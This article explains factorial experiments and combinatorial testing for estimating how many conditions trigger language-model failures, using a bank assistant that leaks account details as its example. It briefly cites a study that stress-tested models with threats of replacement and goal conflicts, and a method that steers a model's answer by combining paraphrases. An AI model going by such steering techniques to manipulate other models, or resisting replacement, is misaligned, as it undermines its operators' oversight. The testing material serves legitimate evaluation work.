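# How many factors it takes to make a language model fail: interaction order estimated with factorial experiments

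## What it means for a failure to depend on several factors

A language model, the kind of system behind chat assistants, may handle a request well in one situation and badly in another. Sometimes a single feature of the situation, such as the language of the request, is enough to cause the failure. Other failures occur only when two or more features are present together. This number matters to testers because the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of features. The standard way to estimate how many features a failure requires is a factorial experiment, in which the tester varies several features at once according to a plan.

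Suppose a bank wants to know when its customer assistant discloses account details without first checking who is asking. The bank picks twelve conditions that vary in real use and gives each two settings. In the table, the system prompt is the instructions that the bank places before every conversation, and JSON is a structured text format that other programs can read.

| Factor | First level | Second level |
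|---|---|---|
| User's language | English | Portuguese |
| Language of the system prompt | English | Portuguese |
| Persona | none | senior adviser |
| Output format | free text | JSON |
| Time pressure | none | urgent |
| Spelling | clean | typos |
| Conversation length | first message | twentieth message |
| Retrieved documents | absent | present |
| Tool access | off | on |
| User's stated profession | none | bank employee |
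| User's tone | polite | hostile |
| Notice that staff monitor the chat | absent | present |

Each condition is a factor, and each of its settings is a level. A configuration, or test case, is one choice of level for every factor. If every factor has two levels, each added factor doubles the number of configurations, so twelve factors give 4,096.

Real experiments can be larger. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, also varied twelve factors, with two to eight levels each. The factors included the calendar date and a threat to replace the AI. Testing every combination would take more than seven million configurations in a single test scenario. The researchers instead drew levels at random and collected 628,653 samples from 23 models in 11 scenarios.

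An alternative that takes fewer tests is to set every factor to its first level and then change one at a time. For the bank, that takes 13 configurations. This can expose any failure that a single change causes, but it misses every failure that needs two. *M³-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) measured how much such testing can miss in models that answer questions about images. Each question came with 40 tests that altered either the image or the text, and 400 that altered both. For two models of the Qwen family, 26–29% of the questions that passed all 40 single-change tests failed at least one of the 400 combined tests. Fewer than 0.6% of the combined tests on those questions failed, so a tester who tried only a handful of combinations per question could easily have seen no failures.

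### Main effects and interactions

Most language models choose each piece of text at random from a set of weighted options, so the same configuration can produce a good answer once and a bad one the next time. The bank therefore runs each configuration repeatedly and estimates its failure rate, the probability that the assistant fails there. Say it begins with a small experiment on output format and time pressure, leaves the other ten factors at their first level, and finds these rates:

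| | No time pressure | Urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | 2% | 6% |
| JSON | 4% | 30% |

JSON adds 2 percentage points to the failure rate when there is no time pressure and 24 points when there is. The main effect of JSON is the average of the two, 13 points. Time pressure adds 4 points without JSON and 26 points with it, so its main effect is 15 points. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (Walwyn, Kingkaew and colleagues, 2026) traces these definitions to Ronald Fisher and Frank Yates, the statisticians who developed factorial experiments for agricultural research. Fisher argued for varying factors together because experimenters usually have no grounds for assuming that one factor acts independently of the rest.

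In the bank's table, JSON and urgency do not act independently. If their effects added up, the rate with both would be 2 + 2 + 4 = 8%. The observed rate is 30%, and the extra 22 points are the interaction. Urgency raises the effect of JSON by 22 points, and JSON raises the effect of urgency by the same amount. Yates halved this difference, which would give 11 points here, so that the experiment estimates the interaction and the main effects with equal precision. The halving does not affect whether an interaction exists.

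An interaction effect of order k is the part of the joint effect of k factors that effects of fewer factors do not account for. For example, language, format and time pressure would have an interaction of order three if the 22-point excess for English users rose to 40 points for Portuguese users, but not if it were the same for both. Published work does not always follow this definition. Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026), in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, tested output format, persona and urgency on programming tasks. Their "three-way interaction" is the gap between the result of a combination and the sum of the three separate effects. That gap also includes any interaction between two of the factors, so a large value shows that the effects do not add up, but does not show that all three factors are needed to produce the shortfall.

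Whether factors interact also depends on the scale used. *Measuring additive interaction using odds ratios*, a methods article from epidemiology, describes statistical interaction as a model-dependent concept for this reason. If the bank had found 12% in the last cell of its table, the result would exceed the additive prediction of 8%, which is an interaction on the additive scale. But there would be no interaction on a multiplicative scale, because JSON alone doubles the 2% rate, urgency alone triples it, and 2% × 2 × 3 = 12%.

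### Trigger order and interaction order

*Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) classifies failures by the number of conditions needed to trigger them. Its example is a microwave oven whose controller fails when the power is "High" and the time is 20 minutes, so the number is two. Similarly, the trigger order of a failure is the number of factor levels in the smallest combination that causes it, or that raises its rate past a stated threshold. Interaction order is instead a property of effects on a chosen scale, and it can be higher or lower than the trigger order.

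Suppose the assistant fails exactly when a Portuguese-speaking user makes an urgent request and the output format is JSON. The trigger order is three, and 512 of the 4,096 configurations fail. A quarter of the JSON configurations fail and none of the free-text ones do, so JSON has a main effect of 25 points, as do urgency and Portuguese. An analyst would also find an interaction between each pair of these factors and one among all three. A main effect therefore doesn't show that one condition is enough to cause the failure.

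Small additive effects can produce the opposite mismatch, a high trigger order without any interaction. Suppose the assistant fails 1% of the time at baseline, each of five conditions adds 4 percentage points regardless of the others, and the bank tolerates failure rates up to 10%. Two conditions bring the rate to 9% and three bring it to 13%, so the trigger order is three even though the conditions don't interact. Boix-Adsera and Tessler (2026), in *Model Hypnosis*, built prompts on much the same principle. They put an irrelevant story before a moral question, estimated how far each paraphrase of each sentence shifted the answer, and combined paraphrases that shifted it the same way. Qwen3-8B answered "no" with 94% probability after the original story and "yes" with 99.93% probability after the rewritten one. Across their experiments, adding up the separate effects on a log-odds scale typically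 explained about three quarters of the variation between prompts. Interactions may explain some of the rest, but most of the steering was possible without them.

A failure can also depend on factors that have no main effects. If the user and the system prompt each use either English or Portuguese, and the assistant fails exactly when the two languages differ, the trigger order is two. The assistant then fails in half of the configurations for each user language and in half for each system prompt language, so neither factor has a main effect and the failure depends only on their interaction.

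The bank can use the effects it has measured to predict results for configurations it never ran, provided that high-order interactions are negligible. If trigger orders are low, it can include every possible trigger in its tests without needing a statistical model.

Epidemiologists make the same distinction. *Assessing Additive Interactions between Protective Factors Using Relative Risk Reduction* defines a "sufficient cause interaction" as one in which some individuals have the outcome only if both exposures are present. An excess over the additive prediction is evidence of such an interaction, provided that neither exposure ever prevents the outcome. If that condition holds for the bank's table, and each request either always or never fails in a given configuration, then at least 22 in 100 requests fail only when JSON and urgency are combined. But it is hard to accept for language models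 that neither factor ever prevents a failure. Jadhav and colleagues found that urgent wording raised GPT-4o-mini's average programming score, so a condition that contributes to failures in one combination may prevent them in another.

### Random outputs and variable wording

Random outputs make a trigger harder to define. The microwave fails every time someone enters the bad settings, whereas a combination of conditions may raise an assistant's failure rate from 1% to 20%. A single test of that combination would miss the problem four times out of five. With random outputs, the trigger order also depends on the failure rate the tester tolerates. In the additive example above, a tolerance of 10% gave a trigger order of three, and a tolerance of 4% would give an order of one.

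Turning off random sampling does not make a single run fully reliable. Wan and Wang had their models always pick the most probable next token. When they re-ran every recorded combined failure of the two Qwen models, about 90% recurred. Of the matched tests that had passed the first time, 0.3–0.6% failed on the re-run.

The other complication is wording, because a label such as "urgent" can stand for thousands of possible sentences, whereas a setting in ordinary software has a definite value. In Järviniemi and colleagues' experiment, the level "conflict", for a clash between the AI's goal and its employer's goals, covered several multi-paragraph messages written around eight different goals. A level called "other" grouped threats against a different AI with mild threats against the one under test, and the texts often changed from one scenario to the next.

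If the bank uses the same urgent sentence in every test, it measures the effect of that sentence. Using many different sentences gives an average effect, which can hide a few phrasings that cause most of the failures. The difference between phrasings can be large, since the paraphrases in Boix-Adsera and Tessler's stories kept the meaning of every sentence and still reversed the answer. A tester can treat phrasing as a separate factor, but that adds configurations and changes the trigger order of any failure that depends on phrasing.

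The order of a failure depends on how the tester divides the situation into factors, even when the texts and images are fixed. In one case from Wan and Wang, the model still answered "Black" when the image was slightly blurred or when the question contained a few misread characters, but it answered "Brown" when both changes were made. If the two factors are whether the image is altered and whether the question is altered, this failure has order two. Wan and Wang also describe each alteration by its kind and its strength, which gives four factors. Only four of the sixteen strength combinations of blur and misread characters failed for this question, so the trigger includes at least one strength as well, and the order is three or four.

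### What a covering array guarantees

A covering array of strength t is a set of configurations in which every combination of levels of any t factors appears at least once. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system with three operating systems, three browsers, two networks and two databases. Of the 36 possible configurations, 34 are valid, and nine well-chosen ones contain every valid pair. Nine are enough because each configuration contains many pairs. Each configuration of the bank's assistant, for example, contains 66 of the 264 possible pairs of levels.

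For three of the bank's factors, four configurations make an array of strength two:

| User's language | Output format | Time pressure |
|---|---|---|
| English | free text | none |
| English | JSON | urgent |
| Portuguese | free text | urgent |
| Portuguese | JSON | none |

Any two columns contain all four pairs of levels, so a failure that needs JSON and urgency can appear in the second row. The failure that needs Portuguese, JSON and urgency cannot appear, because that triple is one of the four that the array leaves out. An array of strength t covers every trigger of order t or lower, but it may or may not include a particular larger combination.

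Covering a combination does not guarantee that its failure will appear, because with random outputs the assistant may pass the one test that contains the trigger. An array also does not identify the cause of a failure. If only the second row above fails, the cause could be English with JSON, English with urgency, JSON with urgency, or all three together. *Faster Location in Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2023) addresses this limitation with larger designs called locating arrays. The coverage guarantee also depends on which factors the tester chooses. In Wan and Wang's experiment, covering all pairs takes 400 tests per question if the altered image and the altered text are the two factors, and 25 if the kind and strength of each alteration are separate factors.

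The right strength t is therefore at least the highest trigger order among the failures that matter. A higher t is safer, but the number of tests rises steeply with t. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that testers can never know the required order in advance, and propose estimating it from the failure records of similar systems. If no failure in a long history of one type of application involved more than four parameters, they would test all combinations of five. In the records they reviewed, which came from conventional software, no failure involved more than six parameters.

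## The software finding that faults involve six or fewer parameters

The limit of six comes from a series of studies that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began in 1999. Many testers at the time ran tests that covered every pair of settings. But according to NIST's *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a 2010 guide, nobody had studied how many conditions real failures require. The researchers read records of past failures and counted the conditions in each. These counts estimate trigger order, but they can't be used to estimate interaction effects because nobody varied the factors in an experiment.

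### Counting conditions in failure reports

Dolores Wallace and Richard Kuhn (2001) reviewed 15 years of recall records from the US Food and Drug Administration, which included 342 recalls of software-controlled medical devices. Kuhn and colleagues later noted that only 109 of these records had enough detail to determine which conditions would reproduce the failure. All but three of the 109 failures needed one or two conditions. The most complex needed four, which Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) list in *Combinatorial Software Testing*: the device had given a dose on demand, 31 days had passed, the pump time was unchanged and the battery was charged.

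In *An Investigation of the Applicability of Design of Experiments to Software Testing*, Kuhn and Reilly (2002) studied bug reports from two open-source projects, the Mozilla web browser and the Apache web server. They used all 194 browser reports marked "Verified, Fixed, Critical" and 171 server reports from an older database, and counted the conditions in each description. For example, one browser report described a "subscribe" window that stayed blank until the user entered a search term. They counted one condition for this report because opening the window was enough to see the problem.

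The third study, by Kuhn and colleagues, covered 329 error reports from the development and integration testing of a large NASA system that collects and stores scientific data. Staff had noted how they found each fault and how they resolved it. The paper does not give a rule for working out the number of conditions from these notes.

NIST later put the results side by side. Each figure below is the percentage of failures that needed the given number of conditions or fewer.

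| Conditions | Medical devices (109) | Browser (194) | Server (171) | NASA database (329) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 29% | 42% | 68% |
| 2 | 97% | 76% | 70% | 93% |
| 3 | 99% | 95% | 89% | 98% |
| 4 | 100% | 97% | 96% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 99% | 96% | 100% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The guide also reports on network security software, where a single condition explained only 17% of failures, two explained 62%, and the maximum was five. The maximum was also five in an aircraft collision avoidance module in which researchers had deliberately inserted errors. Of 3,045 denial-of-service vulnerabilities in a public database, 93% needed only one condition, and three were enough for practically all of them.

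NIST summarized these results as the "interaction rule": one or two factors cause most failures, and progressively fewer failures involve three or more. This wording sets no maximum number of factors. It also allows for large differences between kinds of software. Tests covering all pairs would have exposed 97% of the medical device failures but only 62% of those in network security.

### When covering t factors is as good as testing everything

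Kuhn and colleagues conclude from such data that if every fault in a system has a trigger order of at most t, testing all t-way combinations detects faults as well as testing every configuration. Any configuration that fails must contain a trigger of t or fewer levels. A covering array of strength t includes that trigger in at least one test, so that test fails too. If all the tests pass, every other configuration would also pass. According to *Combinatorial Methods for Testing and Analysis of Critical Software and Security Systems* (Kuhn, Simos and Kacker, 2019), 33 tests could replace 17 billion for a system with 34 on-off switches if no failure needs more than three switches.

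The argument assumes that a test containing the trigger always fails. For this to hold, the system must be deterministic, giving the same output every time for the same input, and no other setting can hide the failure. NIST shows how a setting can hide a failure, using a small program with five true-or-false inputs, a to e. The program returns 1 if a and b are both true. Otherwise it returns 2 if c and d are both true, and if not, it goes on to check e. Suppose a programmer's mistake makes it return 7 instead of 2. Although the fault seems to need only c and d to be true, a test that meets both conditions still passes if a and b are also true, because the program returns 1 before it reaches the faulty line.

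The smallest combination that always causes this failure has three levels, with c and d true and either a or b false. A three-way array is certain to expose the fault, but a pairwise array might miss it. Someone reporting the bug could easily mention only c and d, so parameter counts based on bug reports can be too low.

The inputs must also have a small number of discrete values, or the tester must divide them into ranges within which the system behaves the same way. Kuhn, in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, describes a device that failed when its altitude adjustment was 0 meters and its flow rate was below 2.2 liters per minute. If the lowest flow rate tested were 3 liters per minute, a covering array of any strength would miss this failure. Tests can also miss a failure with a trigger order of one in this way. The Ariane 5 rocket failed because its horizontal velocity exceeded that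 of Ariane 4, and tests limited to the older rocket's velocities would not have revealed the problem. Since most real inputs are continuous or have many possible values, Kuhn and colleagues call their method "pseudoexhaustive" in most cases.

The argument also does not apply to failures that depend on complex sequences of events. The Mars Pathfinder spacecraft failed after a series of events deadlocked critical processes, and a list of settings does not describe such a series. Testers can cover event orders separately. Six events can occur in 720 orders, but ten well-chosen tests include every ordering of any three of them.

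Another premise is that the tester has identified the right factors. A find-and-replace function appears to have two inputs, the search text and the replacement text. One real vulnerability occurred only when both were a single character long. To find it systematically, the tester has to treat text length as a factor, along with other properties such as blanks and quotation marks. Kuhn and Reilly considered the need to identify the right factors harder to meet than the need for low trigger orders. In the browser reports, almost every condition was unique to one bug, so a tester would have needed a very long list of factors to include them all.

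NIST checked the method against exhaustive testing in one case. The exhaustive set had 36,626 tests of how browsers handle events such as clicks and key presses, covering every combination of a reduced set of values. Kuhn, Simos and Kacker report that arrays of strength two and strength three each found 27 of the 72 failures. An array of strength four found all 72 with 1,818 tests, under 5% of the full set. The result supports the method, but it also shows a danger in raising the strength step by step. A tester who stopped after seeing no new failures at strength three would have missed 45 of the 72. Because both test sets used the same reduced values, the comparison could not reveal failures at values that NIST had left out.

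A second experiment used a network simulator with 14 parameters. The researchers looked for configurations that cause deadlock, in which the network stops because its parts are waiting for each other. The 28 pairwise tests found none, 161 three-way tests found two or three, and 752 four-way tests found 14. But 752 random tests found nearly as many, between 10 and 13 on average.

### How firm the limit of six is

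All of these studies count faults that someone found and reported. Kuhn and Reilly acknowledge that people may have been finding the easier bugs, which need fewer conditions. A fault that needs nine particular settings of two-level factors appears in one configuration in 512. If each factor has ten levels, it appears in one in a billion, and users may never encounter it.

Missing information could hide complex failures as well. Wallace and Kuhn had to leave out 233 of the 342 recalls, and complex failures may be harder to describe in a recall notice than simple ones. Kuhn and colleagues also cite a study of software that planned operations on NASA's Deep Space 1 mission, in which tests covering all pairs detected only about half of the bugs in two of the components. The researchers did not investigate how many conditions it took to trigger the remaining bugs.

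Other errors make the counts too high. Reports on the server often listed a whole set of configuration settings, and Kuhn and Reilly suspected that in many cases only one or two of them mattered. This affects the maximum in particular. The percentages for order six correspond to about six server bugs and one browser bug, and the server had no bugs of order five. Kuhn and colleagues concede that some of the failures with high counts may have needed fewer than six conditions. The true maximum in these records could therefore be lower than six, although faults nobody has found could involve more than six conditions.

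The sample is also too small to rule out rare exceptions. The four data sets in the table contain about 800 failures. Even if these were a random sample of all software failures, finding none that involved more than six parameters would be compatible with a true share of up to about 0.4%. A tester of medical or aviation software may still care about a share that small.

By 2019, Kuhn, Simos and Kacker had added data sets for the database MySQL, a newer version of the Apache server and the Chinese operating system NeoKylin, and still no failure involved more than six variables. The only faults of higher order in NIST's publications are artificial. *Estimating Fault Detection Effectiveness* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2014) describes a test program with inserted faults of up to order nine. One test set that covered all five-way combinations detected every fault, because such a set also includes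 many larger combinations.

That result is encouraging for testers. But if a five-way array can catch a nine-way fault, the success of a four-way array in the browser experiment does not prove that all 72 failures had an order of four or less.

Public statements of the rule vary in strength. The Engineer, a British trade magazine, reported that six or fewer variables trigger "practically 100 per cent" of software failures, and quoted NIST's Raghu Kacker as saying that testing combinations of up to six can be as good as exhaustive testing. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a web page last updated in 2024, calls t-way testing "in some sense equivalent" to exhaustive testing if all failures involve t or fewer factors, and adds that there is no guarantee of finding all defects. This more careful version fits the evidence better, because six is the highest count so far in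 a limited set of records, and nothing in the way people write software prevents a failure from requiring seven or more factors.

### Why most known faults have a low order

One likely reason for the low counts is that programs rarely check many variables at once. NIST looked at 7,685 "if" and "while" statements in aircraft software. About 74% involved a single variable, 94% involved one or two, and 98% involved at most three. But 19 statements involved seven or more variables, and one involved 19 variables. A mistake in the code that such a statement controls could easily have a trigger order above six.

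Most of the failures NIST studied needed more conditions than these statements suggest. Nesting may partly explain this. If a program checks whether pressure is low, and only then checks whether volume is high, each statement involves one variable, but a fault inside the inner statement causes a failure only when both conditions are true. Another explanation is that testing removes the simple faults first.

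*Estimating t-way Fault Profile Evolution During Testing* (Kacker and Kuhn, 2016) presents a model based on the distribution of conditions in code and the proportion of t-way combinations that testing has exercised. The model closely reproduces the observed distributions of faults.

A simplified calculation shows how the distribution shifts. Suppose a program has 1,000 faults that follow the pattern of the aircraft software: 741 need one condition, 196 need two, 45 need three, 12 need four and 6 need more. Every factor has two levels, and the developers run random tests and fix each fault as soon as its trigger appears. A particular level appears in half of all tests, a particular pair in a quarter and a particular triple in an eighth. On average, each test therefore removes half of the remaining one-condition faults but only an eighth of the three-condition faults. The results after five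 tests are:

| Conditions needed | Faults at the start | Expected faults after five tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 741 | 23 |
| 2 | 196 | 47 |
| 3 | 45 | 23 |
| 4 | 12 | 9 |
| 5 or more | 6 | 5 |

The total number of faults falls from 1,000 to about 107, and the share that need three or more conditions rises from 6% to about 35%. At each order, the number of faults declines exponentially, but more slowly at higher orders. Kacker and Kuhn likewise found that their model reproduces the basic exponential model of software reliability at each order. Failure records from early development can therefore lead testers to underestimate the strength required for a product that has already been tested heavily.

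Real systems fit this account only partly. Kuhn arranged five of them by approximate number of users, from tens of testers for the NASA database to hundreds of millions of users for network protocols. In that order, the share of failures that need only one condition falls at each step, from 68% to 66%, 42%, 29% and 17%. The share that need one or two conditions falls less regularly, from 93% to 97%, 70%, 76% and 62%. The systems also differ in size and purpose, so the number of users may not be the cause. Kuhn and colleagues had earlier found no clear difference between products in use and systems in development. The medical devices were all products in use, but they had the highest share of failures that need one or two conditions. Better evidence would come from following a single system as its developers find and fix its faults.

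*The Relationship between Software Bug Type and Number of Factors* (Ratliff, Kuhn and colleagues, 2016) compares two types of bug. "Bohrbugs" involve only direct factors and are often easy to reproduce. "Mandelbugs" involve at least one indirect factor, such as the timing of operations or the state of other programs on the same computer, and are usually much harder to reproduce. The paper's analysis suggests that Mandelbugs take more factors to trigger. It concludes that combinatorial testing can find them reliably, but only if the indirect factors are present during the tests. If a tester does not know about such a factor, a failure can look random even in a deterministic program.

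### Premises that a language model breaks

The bank's assistant from the earlier example does not meet the conditions for pseudoexhaustive testing, because the method assumes deterministic outputs and the assistant's are random. The randomness also undermines the usual way of finding the cause of a failure. NIST describes a procedure that lists all combinations in the failing tests and eliminates those that also occur in a passing test. Suppose JSON and urgency together make the assistant fail 20% of the time. The pair will probably also occur in a passing test, and the procedure will then eliminate the real cause.

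The assistant's factor levels are not groups of equivalent inputs either, since a paraphrase can reverse a model's answer. A conversation is also a sequence in which each reply becomes part of the input for the next, so two customers with the same settings for all twelve factors can reach the twentieth message through very different conversations. And no specification lists everything in a prompt that might affect the answer.

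The reason for expecting low trigger orders is also weaker for language models. In ordinary software, a program often reaches a fault only after passing a few checks, and most checks involve one or two variables. A language model calculates each piece of its answer from all the text before it, using numerical weights learned in training. No programmer wrote a separate branch for Portuguese, JSON or urgent requests. The model's failures may still have low trigger orders, but NIST's counts of conditions in code give no reason to expect this.

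The software evidence is more relevant to the conventional code around the model, such as the programs that retrieve documents or read the assistant's JSON output. For the assistant itself, the bank has to measure how the factors combine.

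## How factorial experiments estimate interactions

The bank can measure how a few factors combine by running every configuration of them. Suppose it picks the user's language, the output format and time pressure, and leaves the other nine factors at their first level. The table codes the first level of each factor as −1 and the second as +1. The English rates are the same as in the earlier two-factor experiment, and the Portuguese rates are new.

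| Language (L) | Format (F) | Pressure (P) | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (English) | −1 (free text) | −1 (none) | 2% |
| −1 | +1 (JSON) | −1 | 4% |
| −1 | −1 | +1 (urgent) | 6% |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | 30% |
| +1 (Portuguese) | −1 | −1 | 4% |
| +1 | +1 | −1 | 6% |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | 8% |
| +1 | +1 | +1 | 50% |

### Computing the effects

The main effect of JSON is the average of the four JSON rates minus the average of the four free-text rates, which is 22.5 − 5 = 17.5 percentage points. Statisticians call this kind of difference a contrast.

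Interactions are also contrasts. To find the interaction between format and pressure, the bank multiplies the two codes in each row. The product is +1 if JSON and urgency are both present or both absent, and −1 if only one is present. The rates average 21.5% in the +1 rows and 6% in the −1 rows, so the interaction is 15.5 points. With Yates's halving, the interaction is 11 points for English users and 20 for Portuguese users, which average to 15.5.

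For the three-factor interaction, the bank multiplies all three codes and compares the rows in the same way. The result is 16 − 11.5 = 4.5 points, which is half the difference between 20 and 11. The full set of effects is:

| Effect | L | F | P | LF | LP | FP | LFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points | 6.5 | 17.5 | 19.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 15.5 | 4.5 |

The estimate of each effect uses all eight rates. The columns of codes are also orthogonal, which means that the row-by-row products of any two columns add up to zero. Orthogonality removes any correlation between the estimates of different effects, according to *Process Improvement*, a chapter of NIST's engineering statistics handbook.

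### Recovering the rates from the effects

The bank can recover all eight rates from the overall mean of 13.75% and the seven effects. For each rate, it starts from the mean, adds half of each effect coded +1 in that row, and subtracts half of each effect coded −1. In the last row every code is +1, so the rate is 13.75 + 3.25 + 8.75 + 9.75 + 2.25 + 2.25 + 7.75 + 2.25 = 50%. For an English user with the same format and urgency, the four terms that involve language change sign, and the rate is 30%.

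The effects recover any eight observed rates exactly. Substituting the definitions of the effects turns each recovered rate into a weighted sum of the observed ones. To get the weight of an observed rate, multiply together 1 + ab for each of the three factors and divide by 8, where a and b are the factor's codes (+1 or −1) in the configurations of the recovered and observed rates. The weight is 1 if the configurations are the same, because every term is 2, and 0 if they differ in any factor, because that factor's term is 0.

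In general, the failure rate is a sum of terms, one for each subset of the factors, and each term is a coefficient times the product of the codes of the factors in that subset. This sum is called the Walsh expansion, or the Fourier expansion of a function of two-level variables. Wang, Rachev and Fabozzi (2026), in *The Logic of Factor Portfolios*, use it to split rules for picking stocks, such as "high momentum and low volatility", into the contributions of single signals and of their interactions. The expansion is an identity, so the bank needs assumptions about how the assistant works only if it leaves out some terms or some configurations.

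Some analyses code the first level as 0 instead of −1, which gives different numbers for the same data. The effect of JSON is then its effect when every other factor is at its first level, which is 2 points instead of 17.5. The term for JSON with urgency is 22 points, the term for all three factors is 18, and the terms for the other two pairs are zero. *Probabilistic Factorial Experimental Design for Combinatorial Interventions* (Shyamal, Zhang and Uhler, 2025) gives the conversion. The Walsh coefficient of a set of factors is the sum of the 0/1 terms for that set and every larger set that contains it, each divided by 2 to the power of the number of factors in the term. For JSON with urgency, this gives 22/4 + 18/8 = 7.75, half of the 15.5 points above.

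Jadhav and colleagues use "three-way interaction" for a gap that is also measured from the baseline. For the bank, that gap would be 50 − (2 + 2 + 2 + 4) = 40 points. Readers therefore need to know each study's coding before comparing interaction sizes between studies. The highest order with a nonzero term is the same under both codings.

### The share of variance at each order

Because the columns are orthogonal, the variance of the eight rates equals the sum of the squared Walsh coefficients, excluding the mean. The share of variance at order k is the fraction of this sum that comes from subsets of k factors. In the bank's experiment, the main effects account for 182.2 of the total 257.4 (71%), the two-factor interactions for 70.2 (27%) and the three-factor interaction for 5.1 (2%).

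Main effects can account for a high share of the variation and still predict the worst configuration poorly. Using main effects alone, the bank would predict a failure rate of 35.5% for urgent JSON requests in Portuguese, where the actual rate is 50%. It would also predict −8% for the safest configuration. Adding the two-factor interactions raises the 35.5% prediction to 47.75%.

Random variation in the estimated rates also adds to every squared coefficient, so a small share at a high order may be only noise.

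### What a failure that needs several conditions looks like

Now take the earlier case in which the assistant fails exactly when all three factors are at their second level. Since (1 + L)/2 is 1 for Portuguese and 0 for English, the failure rate is

(1 + L)/2 × (1 + F)/2 × (1 + P)/2 = (1 + L + F + P + LF + LP + FP + LFP)/8.

Every subset of the three factors has the same coefficient, 1/8. There are three main effects, three two-way interactions and one three-way interaction, so they account for 3/7, 3/7 and 1/7 of the variance, respectively.

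The same algebra applies to a failure that needs t factors at their trigger levels. All 2ᵗ − 1 nonempty subsets of those factors have equal weight, and C(t, k) of them contain k factors, so the share at order k is C(t, k)/(2ᵗ − 1). Factors that do not affect the failure have coefficients of zero, so they do not change the shares.

| Trigger order | Main effects | Two-factor interactions | Higher interactions | Size of each main effect |
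|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | – | – | 100 points |
| 2 | 67% | 33% | – | 50 points |
| 3 | 43% | 43% | 14% | 25 points |
| 4 | 27% | 40% | 33% | 12.5 points |
| 5 | 16% | 32% | 52% | 6.3 points |
| 6 | 10% | 24% | 67% | 3.1 points |

A failure with a trigger order of three is therefore fairly easy to notice in main effects, but one with a trigger order of six is not. The same pattern explains why three of the interactions in the bank's first table are equal. Portuguese adds 2 points to the failure rate in three of the four combinations of format and pressure, and 20 points in the fourth. The extra 18 points in that one configuration add 18/4 = 4.5 points to each of the seven effects. Nothing else contributes to LF, LP and LFP, so all three equal 4.5 points.

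Working backward from the shares to the trigger order is harder. Wang and colleagues compare rules that require every condition with rules that require at least one, and find coefficients of the same size in both. If the assistant fails whenever the user is in a hurry or the format is JSON, the trigger order is one, but the shares are 67% and 33%, the same as for a failure that needs both. The two cases differ only in the sign of the interaction, which is positive if the failure needs both conditions and negative if either is enough.

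Three-factor failures can be more misleading. If any two of three conditions are enough to cause a failure, the trigger order is two, but the expansion has no two-factor interactions. Main effects account for 75% of the variance and a three-factor interaction for the other 25%. The trigger order can also be higher than the order of any interaction. Suppose the assistant fails exactly when the user, the system prompt and the retrieved documents all use the same one of two languages. A tester has to fix all three to cause the failure, so the trigger order is three, but two-factor interactions account for all of the variance. To find the trigger order, the bank should use the effects to calculate the failure rate for each configuration, then look for the smallest combination of levels that keeps the rate above its threshold whatever the other factors are.

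### When the trigger levels are rare

So far each level has appeared in half of the configurations. The bank might instead sample real conversations, in which perhaps one in ten users writes in Portuguese, one in ten requests needs JSON and one in ten is urgent. If these conditions occur independently and the assistant fails only when all three are present, it fails in one in a thousand conversations. The failure rate is 1% among Portuguese conversations, 10% among those that also need JSON, and 100% among those that are also urgent.

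To find the shares, let x be 1 when a factor is at its trigger level and 0 otherwise, and let q be the fraction of tests in which x is 1. Each x equals q + (x − q), where the second part averages zero and has variance q(1 − q). Multiplying out the t factors gives C(t, k) terms that contain k deviations, each with variance q²⁽ᵗ⁻ᵏ⁾ × [q(1 − q)]ᵏ. The variance of the failure itself is qᵗ(1 − qᵗ). Dividing gives the share at order k:

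C(t, k) × qᵗ⁻ᵏ × (1 − q)ᵏ / (1 − qᵗ).

This is also the probability that exactly k of the t factors are away from their trigger levels, among the tests that do not fail. If q is small, most of these tests have none of the trigger levels, so most of the variance is at the highest order. For a failure that needs three factors:

| Frequency of each trigger level | Main effects | Two-factor interactions | Three-factor interaction | Size of each main effect |
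|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9/10 | 89.7% | 10.0% | 0.4% | 81 points |
| 1/2 | 42.9% | 42.9% | 14.3% | 25 points |
| 1/10 | 2.7% | 24.3% | 73.0% | 1 point |

Every row describes the same assistant with the same failure, and only the mix of tests differs. When a failure requires a combination of factor levels, the main effects are large if those levels are common in the tests and small if they are rare. An analyst working from conversation logs could therefore find three main effects of one point each, dismiss them as negligible, and miss a combination that fails every time.

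With two-level factors, the tester can avoid this by using each level in half of the tests, however rare it is in use. Balancing helps less when factors have many levels. With ten languages, ten formats and ten tones, even a perfectly balanced experiment uses each level in only a tenth of the tests. The last row gives the shares for a failure that needs one particular language, format and tone. Because the shares depend on how often each level appears, a finding that interactions explain little of the variance does not carry over to an experiment with a different mix of levels.

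### Running half of the configurations

A fractional factorial design runs only some of the possible configurations, so it cannot distinguish some effects from each other.

The four-row covering array shown earlier is a fractional design for three factors. It contains the rows in which the product of the three codes is −1, and their failure rates in the bank's experiment are:

| L | F | P | Failure rate |
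|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −1 | 2% |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | 30% |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | 8% |
| +1 | +1 | −1 | 6% |

From these rows, the bank would estimate the main effect of Portuguese as 7 − 16 = −9 points and conclude that Portuguese makes failures less common. In the full experiment, however, Portuguese raises the failure rate by 6.5 points. The estimates differ because the code for language in these rows is always the negative of the product of the other two codes, so the contrast for L measures L − FP, which is 6.5 − 15.5 = −9. This is called aliasing, and repeating the same four configurations would not remove it.

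NIST's *Confounding (also called aliasing)* explains a quick way to list the aliases. I stands for a column of +1s. The four rows satisfy I = −LFP, the design's defining relation. Multiplying both sides by an effect gives its alias, because a factor that appears twice cancels out. This gives L = −FP, F = −LP and P = −LF, so every main effect is aliased with a two-factor interaction.

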